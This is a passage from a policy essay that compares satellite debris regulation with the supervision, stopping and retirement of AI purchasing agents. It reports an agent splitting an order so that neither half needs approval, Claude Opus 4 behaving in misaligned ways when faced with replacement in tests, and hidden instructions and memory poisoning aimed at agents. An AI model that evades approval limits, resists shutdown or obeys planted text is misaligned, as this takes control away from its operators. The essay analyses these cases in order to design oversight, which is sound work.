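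In HEO's case, nearly all of the scheme's benefit would have come from the authorisation itself, which would have let the agency ask for a disposal plan and require notice of any close approach, provided that the conditions still applied after the sale. The rest of the scheme deals mainly with the reverse case, where a foreign company buys a satellite that Australia launched and Australia stays liable for a craft it no longer controls. The Space Review adds that Australia would also be failing to supervise a national activity. That claim is less convincing, because after the sale the activity more naturally belongs to the buyer's state.

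Recognising foreign regulators takes little effort, and governments have started to make agreements that could support it. The *UK Space Strategy* mentions a memorandum with Luxembourg to make satellite transfers easier, and in the *UK Space Strategy Technical Delivery Annex* (2026) the UK government promised guidance on transfers between jurisdictions for autumn 2026. But The Space Review proposes that Australia recognise only regulators with clear legal authority to license space activities and a record of enforcing their rules. On a strict reading, the United States would fail this test for satellite servicing, since no American agency is clearly responsible for licensing it. Australia would also fail for satellites bought in orbit. In practice, Australia would probably recognise the United States anyway, which would make the test less objective than it looks.

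Bonds solve the problem that a government may never collect a fine from a company abroad. Suppose an operator can earn an extra $500,000 by using up the fuel it should have kept for disposal. If Australia has a 30% chance of collecting a $1 million fine, the expected cost to the operator is $300,000, so the breach is still profitable. If Australia already held a $600,000 bond, the breach would be unprofitable, because tracking would show that the satellite had not come down and Australia would keep the money. The Space Review proposes letting operators use a surety bond, in which an insurer promises the money. At an assumed rate of 2% a year, a $600,000 surety bond would cost the operator $12,000 a year.

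However, a bond large enough to encourage disposal may be far too small to cover the damage from a collision, and money cannot bring down a satellite that has no fuel left. The bond should also stay in place if the buyer resells the satellite, so that the buyer has a reason to choose the next owner carefully.

Seller liability falls on a company that is still within the state's jurisdiction and knows the satellite well. The Space Review proposes that the seller keep a legal presence in Australia, or provide a parent company's guarantee, for as long as the satellite lasts. This could be a heavy burden for a start-up that sells its only satellite and closes. It is fair to hold the seller accountable for what it knew and said at the time of the sale. But holding it responsible for how the buyer operates the satellite ten years later would make it liable for something it doesn't control, which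 is the problem Australia already has.

### When the operator runs out of money

A bankrupt satellite company still has satellites in orbit. Somebody has to pay engineers and ground stations to bring them down, but this earns nothing for the creditors. For constellations, which are large groups of satellites working together, Britain used decommissioning funds to cover the cost of removing the satellites if the operator failed.

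The UK government is now abolishing these funds. According to the September 2026 outcome of the UK Space Agency's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2023), the existing funds "will be wound up", and the Civil Aviation Authority will balance risk and proportionality when it considers deposits or other security. The government's *New space strategy will bolster UK defences against threats from space* gives the reason as "a more proportionate approach to monitoring operators' financial health". According to the strategy itself, abolition will also free up "millions of pounds" for operators to invest.

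The government has a reasonable case. A company can't build satellites with money held in a fund, and if it never fails, it will have tied up that money for nothing. A failed constellation may also be worth buying. OneWeb went bankrupt in March 2020 with 74 satellites in orbit, and the British government and the Indian company Bharti bought it and kept the network going.

But monitoring a company's finances only reveals that the money is running out. By then, the operator is least able to provide a deposit, and demanding one might bankrupt it. The regulator would need to demand the deposit while the company could still pay, for instance once it had less than 12 months of cash left. The press release sets no such trigger. A buyer like OneWeb's is also least likely to appear when the satellites are old or faulty and most need to be removed.

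Other parts of the same package also move risk to the taxpayer. For licence applications received after 1 December 2026, an operator's liability is limited to £50 million by default, but the operator can ask for a limit of £20 million or zero. The initial criteria for a lower limit are whether the operator has completed security assessments and how it educates itself about sustainability. Neither measures whether it can afford to dispose of its satellites.

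A decommissioning fund would be pointless for most AI agents, because switching one off costs almost nothing. The danger is that nobody would do it. If the forty-person firm collapsed, its purchasing agent could go on ordering paper until the card stopped working, with nobody reading the daily summary. The liquidator should therefore receive a list of the firm's agents, and the power to pause them, on the first day.

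An agent that other businesses depend on needs to keep running for a while after its operator fails. If a company that runs payroll for hundreds of others becomes insolvent, its customers need time to move, and somebody has to pay for computing and staff until they do. The supervisor could require security equal to two months' running costs. At $30,000 a month, that would be $60,000, and a surety charging the same 2% would provide it for $1,200 a year. That is a small expense for an agent that already needs an individual licence, but it isn't worth requiring for one that buys envelopes.

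### Which changes need a record, notice or approval

Operators change their plans far more often than they are sold or go bankrupt. Under the FCC's new rules, a satellite company must follow its debris mitigation plan and notify the agency of any significant change within 30 days. If the change would alter a certification in its licence application, the company must apply to modify the licence. The FCC therefore learns of significant changes but concentrates on those that undermine what it relied on when it granted the licence.

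Agents could follow the same pattern with shorter deadlines, since the purchasing agent takes more than 8,000 actions in 30 days. The operator would record every change in the action log. It would also have to notify the supervisor of some changes, and a few would need the supervisor's approval first.

| Change | A record is enough | Notice to the supervisor | Fresh approval before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
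| New model version | It passes the operator's test | The agent has an individual licence, or the test reveals a fault that other operators may share | The licence names the model, or the new version fails a test that the licence requires |
| New tools | The tool only reads public information | The tool takes the operator over the registration threshold | The tool can move other people's money or control equipment that could injure someone |
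| Wider permissions | They stay within the class permission | They take the operator over the registration threshold | They exceed the class permission or the licence |
| Altered instructions | New wording or a different preferred supplier | A new kind of task for a registered agent | An instruction that removes a required safeguard, or a use that needs a licence |
| New owner | Shares change hands but the same people stay in control | A registered operator is sold; both sides give notice before the handover | A licensed agent passes to another company |
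| Developer's closure | Another company takes over updates on the same terms | Updates will stop; notice within seven days | A licensed agent is to keep running without updates for more than 90 days |

The row on ownership follows the General Assembly's recommendation that states require transfers to be either approved or reported. A sale of the purchasing firm would only need to be recorded if the firm was below the threshold. The new owner should still review the agent's permissions, because its card, email account and notes on past orders would come with the business.

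Small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is big enough to trigger a review. If the office manager raised the agent's $2,000 monthly limit by 10% every month, it would reach about $6,300 after a year. The operator should therefore compare each change with the last reviewed version, not just with last month's settings.

Some will find even these requirements excessive. A firm may adjust its agent's instructions several times a week, and a supervisor would learn little from receiving every revision. This is why many entries in the table require only a record, which the software can make automatically. The drawback is that the supervisor may not discover a badly judged change until it inspects the log or receives an incident report.

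### The EU test of "substantial modification"

Under the AI Act, by contrast, a supplier will have to assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification", once the Act's high-risk duties apply. A change is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system.

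A company takes on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. If the office manager used the purchasing agent to sort job applications, the firm could become the supplier of a high-risk system, with far more duties than before.

The test suits a machine that gets a new part every few years, but it works poorly for software that changes every fortnight. Assessing 26 updates a year at three weeks each would take a supplier 78 weeks. The supplier can avoid most of this work by deciding that an update does not affect compliance, but it may not know that until it has tested the new version, which is much of the work of an assessment. Suppliers also assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the company that would have to do the work usually decides whether it is needed.

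The exception for planned changes could help, but it could also be stretched to cover almost any update. A supplier that wrote "we will improve the model regularly" in its original assessment could argue that it had planned every later version. American medical-device law handles planned changes better. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that describes the software changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then make those changes without applying again. An EU supplier could write an equally specific plan, and the authorities should apply the exception only to plans with that much detail.

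An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has modified it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's first vending-machine trial, Claude at first found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly. Later it proposed delivering products in person, in a blue blazer and red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Nobody had modified the system, so a rule triggered by modifications would have missed the change. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that occasional checks leave regulators poorly equipped to intervene.

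The FCC's question, whether a change makes a certification untrue, is easier to answer. The same question could be applied to an agent's conditions. If an update leaves every condition true and the agent passes its test, the operator records the update and carries on. This check would miss new dangers that the conditions don't mention, so the monitor and the incident reports would still have to catch them.

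### A model replaced overnight

Suppose the company that hosts the purchasing agent moves all its customers to a new model overnight. The firm's conditions require a new version to repeat 20 past orders in a test before it takes over, but nobody has told the firm about the change.

The harness can enforce the condition anyway, as long as the host gives every version its own identifier. When the agent starts its stock check at half past seven, the harness finds a version that the firm has not approved. It alerts the office manager and blocks payments and outgoing email. The agent can still read the stock list and compare prices, which does no harm.

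The harness then runs the 20 orders with payments switched off. In 18 cases the new model buys what the old one bought, and in another it finds the same paper for less at an approved supplier. But in the last case it splits a $230 order between two suppliers so that neither half needs approval, where the old model had asked the manager first. The manager rejects the new version and asks the host to restore the old one. If the host has already deleted it, the agent stays paused and someone orders the paper by hand.

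Even if all 20 orders had gone well, the evidence would have been thin, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the same 95% limit as for incident rates. Past orders also test only ordinary work, so the firm should add a few product pages with harmless hidden instructions. It could then halve the daily spending limit to $200 for the first two weeks, to limit its losses while the new model places about six real orders.

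Having every customer do all of this alone would be wasteful. If the host had 10,000 customers and each ran 20 test orders, they would run 200,000 tests and learn mostly the same thing. The host should test for common faults, such as obeying hidden text and splitting orders, and publish the results. Each customer would then have to check only its own tools and suppliers, and the supervisor would receive one notice from the host instead of thousands from customers.

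The host should also give 14 days' notice of a new version and keep the old one available for 30 days after the switch, although running both costs money. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the old version, the host should replace it at once and tell its customers the same day. The harness would still hold payments until the new version had passed the firm's test.

### Models that anyone can download

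All these arrangements depend on a host or developer that still controls the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see what the copies are doing, stop people from retraining them to remove the safeguards, or make anyone install a corrected version. The copies keep working even if the developer closes.

One response is to hold the developer responsible for whatever happens after release. The developer chose to release the model, knows it best and may have far more money than the people who use it. Victims can't get compensation from an operator that hides or has no assets. Developers would also have less reason to test their models before release if they never had to pay for the harm those models caused.

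But a duty of continuing supervision works only if somebody can supervise. A developer can't monitor every copy of a downloadable model, so it could comply only by not releasing the model, and the rule would amount to a ban. Some models may be dangerous enough to justify a ban, but a legislature should decide that openly rather than impose one by accident. A ban would also take away the benefits of downloadable models. Hospitals can run them without sending patient records to another company, researchers can examine their inner workings, and small firms can avoid depending on a host that may raise its prices or close.

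The operator is in a much better position to perform the duty, because it controls the agent's permissions whoever made the model. With a downloaded model, it also decides when to update. If the purchasing firm ran a downloaded model, the version that passed the test in March would still be running in September unless the firm replaced it. In that respect, a downloaded model is easier to supervise than a rented one. But a known flaw also stays in place until the firm acts, so the operator should have to check for published warnings, perhaps once a month.

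The developer would still have obligations if operators carried the continuing duty. Under a sensible division, based on the Australian proposal for sellers, the developer would answer for the model's condition at release and for the accuracy of what it published about the model. Because it can't take the release back, it should test the model more severely than one it only rents out, and should also test a version that testers have retrained to remove the safeguards. For as long as it stayed in business, it would have to publish any serious flaw it later learned of. A bond would not work well, because nobody can estimate the harm from an unlimited number of copies, and a sum large enough to matter would keep universities from releasing anything.

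Many people will retrain a published model and pass it on, and each of them should be responsible for the changes they make. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. A test based on how the change affects the model would cover more of the dangerous changes, though it would be harder to apply.

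Most operators of downloaded models are not hiding. Many rent computers from a cloud company, which could pass on warnings and require customers who cross the threshold to register. A small firm with its own machines should ideally use harness software with the standard limits built in. Criminals will ignore these measures and any notice from the developer. The authorities would have to find them by tracing the payments, stolen accounts and rented computers that their agents use.

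## Stopping an agent and retiring it

A satellite needs fuel to leave its orbit safely, so its operator has to keep some in reserve for years instead of using it to earn money. Shutting down an AI agent safely also depends on things the operator must keep ready, such as a current list of the agent's accounts and a person who can get into them.

### How EchoStar-7 ran short of fuel

DISH launched EchoStar-7, a television satellite, in early 2002, more than two years before the FCC adopted its debris rules. The Space Review's *The FCC’s authority in regulating orbital debris* explains how the satellite came to have a disposal plan. In 2010 DISH asked to move it by 0.2 degrees and argued that so small a move gave the FCC nothing new to assess. The FCC informally advised DISH to file a plan anyway, and DISH agreed. In the plan, which the FCC approved in 2012, DISH promised to raise the satellite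 at the end of its life to at least 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, which is about 35,786 kilometres up, where satellites stay over one point on the Earth.

According to an American presentation on the website of UNOOSA, the UN's space office, the plan included reserving enough fuel for this climb. The amount is small, roughly what a satellite uses in two or three months of holding its position. DISH expected to start in May 2022. But in February the satellite no longer responded to manoeuvres as expected, and DISH found that very little fuel was left. It told the FCC at once. By May DISH had used the remaining fuel, and the satellite had climbed only 122 kilometres.

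In October 2023 DISH admitted liability and paid $150,000, in what the FCC called its first enforcement action over space debris. SpaceNews reports that the company also agreed to improve how it tracks propellant, give more detail on how and when it will dispose of each satellite, train its staff and appoint a senior manager to oversee compliance. DISH pointed out that the FCC had not specifically found that EchoStar-7 was a debris hazard. The FCC had indeed said only that the lower orbit "could pose" concerns, but DISH had still broken a binding promise.

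DISH had a plan for ten years and reported the problem promptly, but its satellite still lacked the fuel to carry out the plan. Fuel is hard to measure in orbit because liquid floats in a weightless tank. Engineers estimate what is left from past burns and tank pressure, and small errors add up over two decades. An operator therefore has to reserve enough fuel to cover the error as well as the climb to a disposal orbit. If disposal takes 10 kilograms and the estimate could be wrong by 8, the operator should start while the estimate is still at least 18. Every year, a supervisor should ask for the estimated fuel left, the possible error and the amount disposal needs, because it can't check a plan that only promises "adequate fuel".

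### What regulators require before the end

American operators used to have only a guideline to bring satellites down from low orbits within 25 years of the end of their missions. In 2022 the FCC adopted a binding limit of five years. The FCC keeps that limit in Part 100 for satellites that end their missions below 2,000 kilometres and will fall back without steering. Within those five years, operators must finish "as soon as practicable".

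The five years start when the satellite can no longer manoeuvre to avoid a collision or, if it never could, when it finishes its main task. A satellite that can't manoeuvre usually can't lower its orbit either, so its operator has to lower it beforehand, far enough for the thin upper atmosphere to bring it down the rest of the way.

Part 100 adds an exception for "catastrophic failure of satellite components", which the rule for geostationary satellites already had. This is reasonable, since nobody can move a dead satellite, but an operator might use it to excuse the failure of a part it had neglected for years. The operator would find it hard to describe an empty tank as a failed component. For agents, such an exception would rarely be justified, because the host or the card company can usually cut off an agent even when the operator's software has failed.

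Under *Disposal Phase and End of Life*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), licensees that applied after 31 January 2026 no longer need permission to dispose of a satellite. They must keep their end-of-life plan up to date and follow it, send the CAA any changes as soon as possible, and report when disposal begins and whether it went as intended. New licences already contain these terms, according to slides from the CAA's *Space Launch & Orbit Group (SPLOG) Meeting* (2026).

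The regulator gives up its last chance to object, but that chance was probably of little use. It could hardly order a company to leave an ageing satellite where it was, and a delay might leave the company without the fuel it needed. The regulator can do more good by examining the plan earlier. The minimum contents Britain sets for such a plan also suit an agent.

| What a British plan must cover | What the purchasing firm would write |
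|---|---|
| Who controls the satellite during disposal | The office manager, with the bookkeeper as deputy |
| How disposal will work | The manager takes over open orders, removes the agent's access and keeps its log |
| The subsystems needed, and their condition | The manager's own logins at all 12 suppliers, last tested on 1 March; a current list of the agent's accounts |
| When disposal begins | The firm stops using the agent, the host closes, or the agent buys nothing for six months |
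| Changes that trigger a review of the plan | A new tool, a new supplier account or a new office manager |

The third row is the firm's equivalent of a fuel reserve, and it too can run down unnoticed. The manager may leave, a supplier may send its login codes to a mailbox that only the agent reads, or the staff may forget how to order by hand. Twice a year, someone should log in to each account and cancel a small order without the agent's help.

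Operators also need a duty that continues after they lose permission to operate. Under Part 100, a company whose licence the FCC has revoked or terminated must keep control of each satellite until it leaves orbit. The satellite is just as dangerous without a licence, and usually only the former licensee can steer it.

This principle is right, but the wording has gaps. A licence terminates automatically when, among other events, a failure leaves the satellite permanently unable to communicate, and after that nobody can control it. If the wording is read literally, the duty would never end for a geostationary satellite, because the satellite stays in its disposal orbit. The two sections that impose the duty also don't mention permission for the radio commands needed to perform it.

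A supervisor of agents could avoid the last problem by replacing a withdrawn permission with a limited one for winding down. The purchasing firm could then cancel orders, pay for deliveries and return goods, but not buy anything new. It would have to keep its log and remain reachable until everything was closed. Without such a permission, a firm that obeyed at once might lock itself out of its supplier accounts and leave its orders open.

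### Who may stop an agent, and how fast

An emergency stop has to work within seconds and be easy to reverse, whereas retirement is permanent and can take weeks. If the office manager can stop an agent only by deleting it, they will hesitate, and the deletion may destroy the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A stop suspends the agent, which removes its authority but leaves its records intact.

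| Who may order a stop | When | Who may restart the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone at the purchasing firm | On suspicion | The office manager |
| The host | An agent exceeds its limits, or a fault affects many customers | The host, then each customer for its own agent |
| The card company or a supplier | It suspects fraud; it can refuse only its own dealings | The same company |
| The supervisor | Outsiders are at serious risk and the operator can't be reached or won't act | The supervisor, or a court on appeal |

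Needlessly stopping the purchasing firm's agent would only delay a delivery of paper, so anyone at the firm should be able to stop it. Mistakenly stopping an agent that orders medicine could harm patients, so its operator should let only trained staff stop it and keep at least one of them on duty at all times.

The FCC's new rules are a useful precedent for giving a supervisor the power to stop an agent. The agency may order an operator to stop its radio emissions temporarily if the operator breaks a rule or licence condition, or during an investigation. It may also do so over unpaid fees, which would be a bad reason to stop an agent that other people depend on. A power to act on suspicion is easy to abuse, so an order to stop an agent should expire after, say, 72 hours unless the supervisor gives written reasons for extending it.

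Part 100 also requires satellite terminals on ships, aircraft and vehicles to switch themselves off within 100 milliseconds if they exceed their emission limits. They must switch off just as quickly when their control centre sends a "disable transmission" command, and stay off until someone has corrected the problem. An agent's harness can similarly check before every tool call whether a limit or a stop command applies.

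People take much longer. It took 18 minutes for a person to begin reviewing OpenAI's September case. Assuming an eight-hour day, the purchasing agent would take about 15 actions in that time, and the company with 5,000 such agents would see about 75,000. A monitor should therefore be able to pause an agent without waiting for a person when the monitor gives a very high score to an action that nobody can undo. A person should then decide whether to restart the agent.

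### Making sure that a stop works

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined the controls for approval, cancellation and time limits in six widely used agent software packages. None reliably prevented further actions after a stop. In every package with an approval step, for example, a request for approval paused one branch of the agent's work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. If the purchasing agent were preparing two orders at once, the manager could reject one and find that the other had already gone out.

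The everyday risk is lower than this suggests, because in realistic tasks the models usually took one action at a time. But hidden instructions could make a model take several actions at once, so the control was least reliable during an attack. Khan also built a gate outside the agent software that every action with an outside effect had to pass through. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and delayed each action by about a millisecond, but it works only if the agent can't bypass it.

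A small firm already has a rough version of such a gate. Its card company can freeze the card and its email provider can suspend the mailbox, whatever the agent software is doing. The manager should know how to reach both quickly.

Stopping an agent also should not depend on its cooperation. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other option. This is weak evidence about a purchasing agent, because the situations were artificial and the model is an older one, but a control outside the agent costs little more than one inside it. Blycha and colleagues favour revoking the agent's credentials, which also cuts off its sub-agents. However, a copy of the agent can still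 use an old credential until the business it is dealing with learns that it has been revoked.

Some tasks will be half-finished when the stop takes effect. If the agent has sent nothing, the manager can discard the task. If a supplier has accepted an order, the manager can keep or cancel it. If the agent sent a payment and received no answer, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the manager should check with the card company before anyone tries again. Restarting the agent can also duplicate an action. Khan found software that did this by repeating a step from the beginning after a pause. Each order should have its own reference number so that the supplier can refuse a duplicate.

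Stopping an agent completely can do more damage than the fault if other people rely on it. Blycha and colleagues propose narrowing what the agent may do instead, under terms and notice periods the parties have agreed beforehand. Suppose a payroll agent starts behaving strangely the day before payday. It could lose the power to add payees or change bank details but still pay last month's approved salaries to the same accounts. Some employees would get the wrong amount, which someone would have to correct, but most could pay their rent. An operator should list the services that depend on its agent and decide in advance how each would continue without it.

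The only convincing way to test a stop is to check where its effects would appear. The host can set up a dummy supplier and have the agent start a purchase, run a sub-agent and schedule another order for the next morning. Someone then stops the agent and counts what the dummy supplier receives, including the next morning. A "stopped" message on the agent's own screen is very weak evidence that it has stopped. Hosts can automate this test, and 3,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The purchasing firm could run one test a year and another whenever its agent software changed.

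### Agents that nobody retired

The available figures suggest that many organisations lose track of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Only 21% reported having a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% reported discovering agents in the past year that they had not known about. Many agents kept their permissions after they were no longer needed, a problem the alliance calls "retirement debt".

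The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that a third of organisations did not know how often they replaced their agents' passwords and keys, and 9% replaced them rarely or never. SecurityBrief US reports that 78% of organisations in an alliance survey had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

These numbers need some caution because Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the January survey and helped write its questions. The respondents also described their own organisations, and nobody counted the abandoned agents or traced the harm they did. Still, the results are plausible, since creating an agent takes minutes and a forgotten one may cost so little that nobody has a reason to look for it.

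Independent evidence is more limited. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents and other materials about agents. Only two clearly set out how to recover from an agent's actions or reverse them, and another 38 did so in part. According to the review, these counts are not an estimate of how common such controls are, because companies may have controls they don't publish.

Credentials that expire by default would deal with much of the problem. A satellite in a very low orbit comes down within a few years even if its operator has disappeared. Similarly, an agent whose access expires every 90 days becomes harmless unless someone renews that access. But a useful agent may stop because its manager is on holiday. The software should therefore send several warnings to the manager and a deputy, and an agent that others depend on should lose its powers in stages.

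### Retiring the purchasing agent with orders still open

Closing an agent's account may not stop the work it has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that could easily happen to the purchasing firm. An agent puts a job in another company's queue and reserves what the job needs. Its owner then cancels the agent, revokes its login and sees the program exit, but the other company has already accepted the job and carries it out anyway.

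Suppose the firm is replacing its agent with a finished purchasing service. The agent has paid $140 for paper that will arrive in three days. It has also ordered $95 of cleaning supplies, which the supplier will charge for when it sends them. Another supplier owes the firm a $60 refund. The firm also has a monthly coffee delivery that costs $45, which the manager approved in the spring.

| Step | What to do | For the purchasing agent |
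|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | List what the agent can use, has started and has promised, from its log and from outside records | 12 supplier accounts, a mailbox, a card and a folder; four open matters |
| 2. Credentials | Check that a person can get into each account, then remove the agent's access | The manager logs in and changes the passwords; the card accepts charges only from the cleaning and coffee suppliers |
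| 3. Scheduled jobs | Cancel them in the agent software and at outside services | The daily stock check and two suppliers' price alerts |
| 4. Sub-agents | End every permission that came only from this agent | Two sub-agents that read supplier websites |
| 5. Stored memory | Seal a copy, then delete the working version | Notes on past orders and suppliers |
| 6. Outstanding commitments | A named person completes, cancels or takes over each one | Receive the paper, pay for the cleaning supplies, cancel the coffee, wait for the refund |
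| 7. Logs | Keep them where people can read them without the agent | 12 months from the last entry, or until any dispute is over |
| 8. Confirmation | Ask outside parties what remains, and update any register entry | A full month's card statement with no unexpected charge |

The order of the first two steps matters most. If the manager changed the passwords before checking who else could log in, there might be nobody who could cancel the coffee. Closing the card on the first day would also be a mistake, because the cleaning supplier could not collect its money and the refund might get lost. Restricting the card to two suppliers leaves the firm with $140 of expected charges and little risk of new ones.

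The firm should also delete the agent's name from every list of permitted users, as well as ending its current session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked identity may remain registered and trusted in other systems, where someone could revive it. The agent's mailbox should forward to the manager for a few months, since suppliers will keep writing to it. The firm should not give the mailbox to the next agent, which might read old messages containing hidden instructions.

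Retiring an agent is harder when other agents also use its sub-agents. *VERA* (2026) argues that an organisation should withdraw the particular delegation instead of shutting down everything beneath the retired agent. If the accounts department has separately authorised one of the website readers, that reader should keep running for the accounts department alone. But a sub-agent that has lost its last source of authority must stop, even if it runs on another company's machines. The purchasing firm would have to ask the freight company to confirm that such a sub-agent had stopped.

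*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that learn as they work, advises sealing the agent's memory before deleting it. A harmful note may have spread into summaries, search indexes, cached plans and files that other agents share, and investigators can't trace it once the original is gone. If a dishonest seller had persuaded the agent to record the seller as a trusted supplier, the new purchasing service might import that rating with the rest of the firm's data. *AI Debris* (2026) uses its title as a term for effects like this that remain after an organisation has withdrawn a system.

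For the last step, Zhu and Wang distinguish three results: the authority has ended, something is still active, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. They don't count a lack of response as success. If the coffee supplier never answers, the manager should record the result as unknown, have the card company block the supplier, and check the next statement. Confirming that the agent's authority has ended doesn't undo what it has already ordered, so the paper already on the van will still arrive.

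Zhu and Wang prove that their method is sound under stated assumptions, and it gave the right result in all 17 of their test cases, but none of the tests involved real outside providers. The method also relies on evidence that few stationery suppliers could produce, so the firm has to fall back on a card statement.

The eight steps might take the manager of an agent that buys envelopes only two hours, spread over six weeks, because the host can do most of the work on the inventory, scheduled jobs, sub-agents and logs automatically. An agent that only reads public websites and has no account or card needs little more than a saved log and a deleted login.

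### Retiring a model is a different job

Developers also retire models, but this does not retire the agents that run on them. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on that model and nobody at the firm sees the notice. On 22 January the agent can no longer choose or order anything, but it still has a valid card, a mailbox and 12 supplier accounts. Coffee deliveries continue, and the stock check starts and fails every morning. If the agent software switches to another model automatically, the agent may continue on one the firm has never tested, unless the harness blocks unapproved versions. By contrast, when the firm retires the agent, it removes the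 card and the accounts, but the model keeps working for everyone else.

The firm may easily miss the notice. Anthropic emails customers actively using the model through its own interface, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of their services. A firm that gets its agent from a host may have no direct contact with any of these companies, so the host should have to pass the notice on within a few days. Sixty days is then ample time to test a replacement on past orders.

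Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company's stated reasons include users who value a particular model, research on older models, how models behaved in tests where they faced replacement and, "most speculatively", the models' possible welfare.

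Preserving retired models could also help a supervisor investigate incidents. If the purchasing agent leaked an invoice in December 2026, an investigator might want to rerun the situation on the same model. The firm would still have its log the following summer, but Opus 4.5 would have been unavailable since January. Anthropic would still have the weights, but its preservation commitment gives outsiders no right to use them. A supervisor could require developers to restore a retired model for an investigation for as long as operators have to keep their logs. This would cost far less than keeping the model open to the public, because the developer would need to run it only for investigators.

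## Judging whether the supervision works

A regulator can license every operator and collect every report without changing how any operator behaves. To judge supervision by its results, someone has to measure the behaviour it aims to change and then check what else could explain any improvement. This is possible for satellites because anyone with a good radar can see whether an operator has cleared its orbit.

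### Do operators clear their orbits?

In its latest annual survey of objects in orbit, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) estimates how often operators clear the region below 2,000 kilometres after their missions end. It uses tracking data instead of asking the owners, because some would not reply and others are hard to identify. ESA normally counts a satellite as retired once it has gone a full calendar year without adjusting its orbit, and then calculates how long it will take to fall. Satellites without engines never adjust their orbits, so ESA estimates their retirement dates from the working lives of similar satellites.

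A satellite is "naturally compliant" if its working orbit is low enough that it will fall out of orbit within 25 years without help. The others need a deliberate manoeuvre. Over the past decade, operators successfully disposed of between 5% and 85% of the satellites that needed one, depending on the year, with a rising trend. Under a stricter five-year limit, the range was 5% to 65%.

Large satellites do worse than small ones. Of the satellites above 1,000 kilograms retired since 2020, 57% met the 25-year limit. Most of these needed no disposal effort, because 37% of the whole group were already in orbits low enough to comply. Another 9% came down in a controlled re-entry, and about 10% complied after some other manoeuvre. ESA saw no attempt at disposal for 39% of the group, although some may have broken down before their operators could try.

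The common target is to dispose of 90% of retired satellites successfully. ESA considers that too low to reduce the amount of debris and wants success rates close to 100% soon. A fixed rate also permits more failures as traffic grows. At 90% success, 100 satellites are left behind if 1,000 retire in a year, and 1,000 if 10,000 retire. The number of AI agents can grow much faster than the number of satellites, so their supervisor should publish the number of failures as well as the rate.

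The rising trend may not be entirely due to regulation. Part of it comes from large constellations, which mostly use low orbits. Almost 90% of their satellites would meet the 25-year limit without any manoeuvre. A low orbit also shortens the delay on an internet connection, so a company may choose one for commercial reasons. Rules may have helped, because an operator that must clear its orbit anyway has one more reason to start low. But ESA's figures don't show how much each motive contributed. ESA also deliberately leaves out who owns each satellite, so nobody can use its figures to check whether states with strict licensing get better results, or whether licence shopping does harm.

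Geostationary orbit is a better test, because nothing there falls back by itself. Over the past decade, operators tried to move between 85% and 100% of retiring satellites out of the way each year, and succeeded with 70% to 90%. The trend was upward, with notable exceptions in 2015 and in 2022, the year EchoStar-7 ran short of fuel. Even here, operators have their own reason to move a retiring satellite, since they often want its position for a replacement.

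A supervisor of agents should likewise separate compliance that takes effort from compliance that happens by default. Suppose operators retire 1,000 agents in a year, and 900 of them use credentials that expire automatically. Operators have to remove the other 100 agents' access by hand, and do so for only 40. The overall success rate is 94%, but the 40% rate better shows how operators behave when compliance takes effort. Automatic expiry is still a success, and probably a cheaper one than any inspection could achieve, but the supervisor can take credit for it only if its rules led software makers to add the feature.

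A government could also test whether supervision makes a difference by phasing it in. Operators with odd registration numbers might start sending half-yearly returns in January, and those with even numbers in July. The supervisor would then compare the harm each group caused in the first six months. It would have to count losses that victims, banks and insurers reported, because operators under the new duty would report more incidents than the others. The six-month delay would be acceptable for agents that order office supplies but not for agents that control hospital equipment.

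### A disposal rule that never arrived

Disposal rates measure operators' behaviour, so they leave out rules that a regulator proposed but failed to impose. In September 2023, the FAA proposed one such rule, which would have required launch companies to remove their rockets' upper stages and other launch debris within 25 years. Upper stages carry satellites the last part of the way into orbit. Companies could have let a stage burn up in the atmosphere, steered it into a broad area of ocean or moved it to an acceptable disposal orbit. ProPublica reports that they would also have had to submit a disposal plan before launch, and that the rule covered any piece larger than five millimetres.

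The FAA withdrew the proposal on 15 January 2026. Its notice of withdrawal, *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026), explains that the agency wants to study the 40 comments it received. Six were about costs, and seven questioned the agency's authority to do some of what it proposed. The FAA can still propose another rule but did not promise one.

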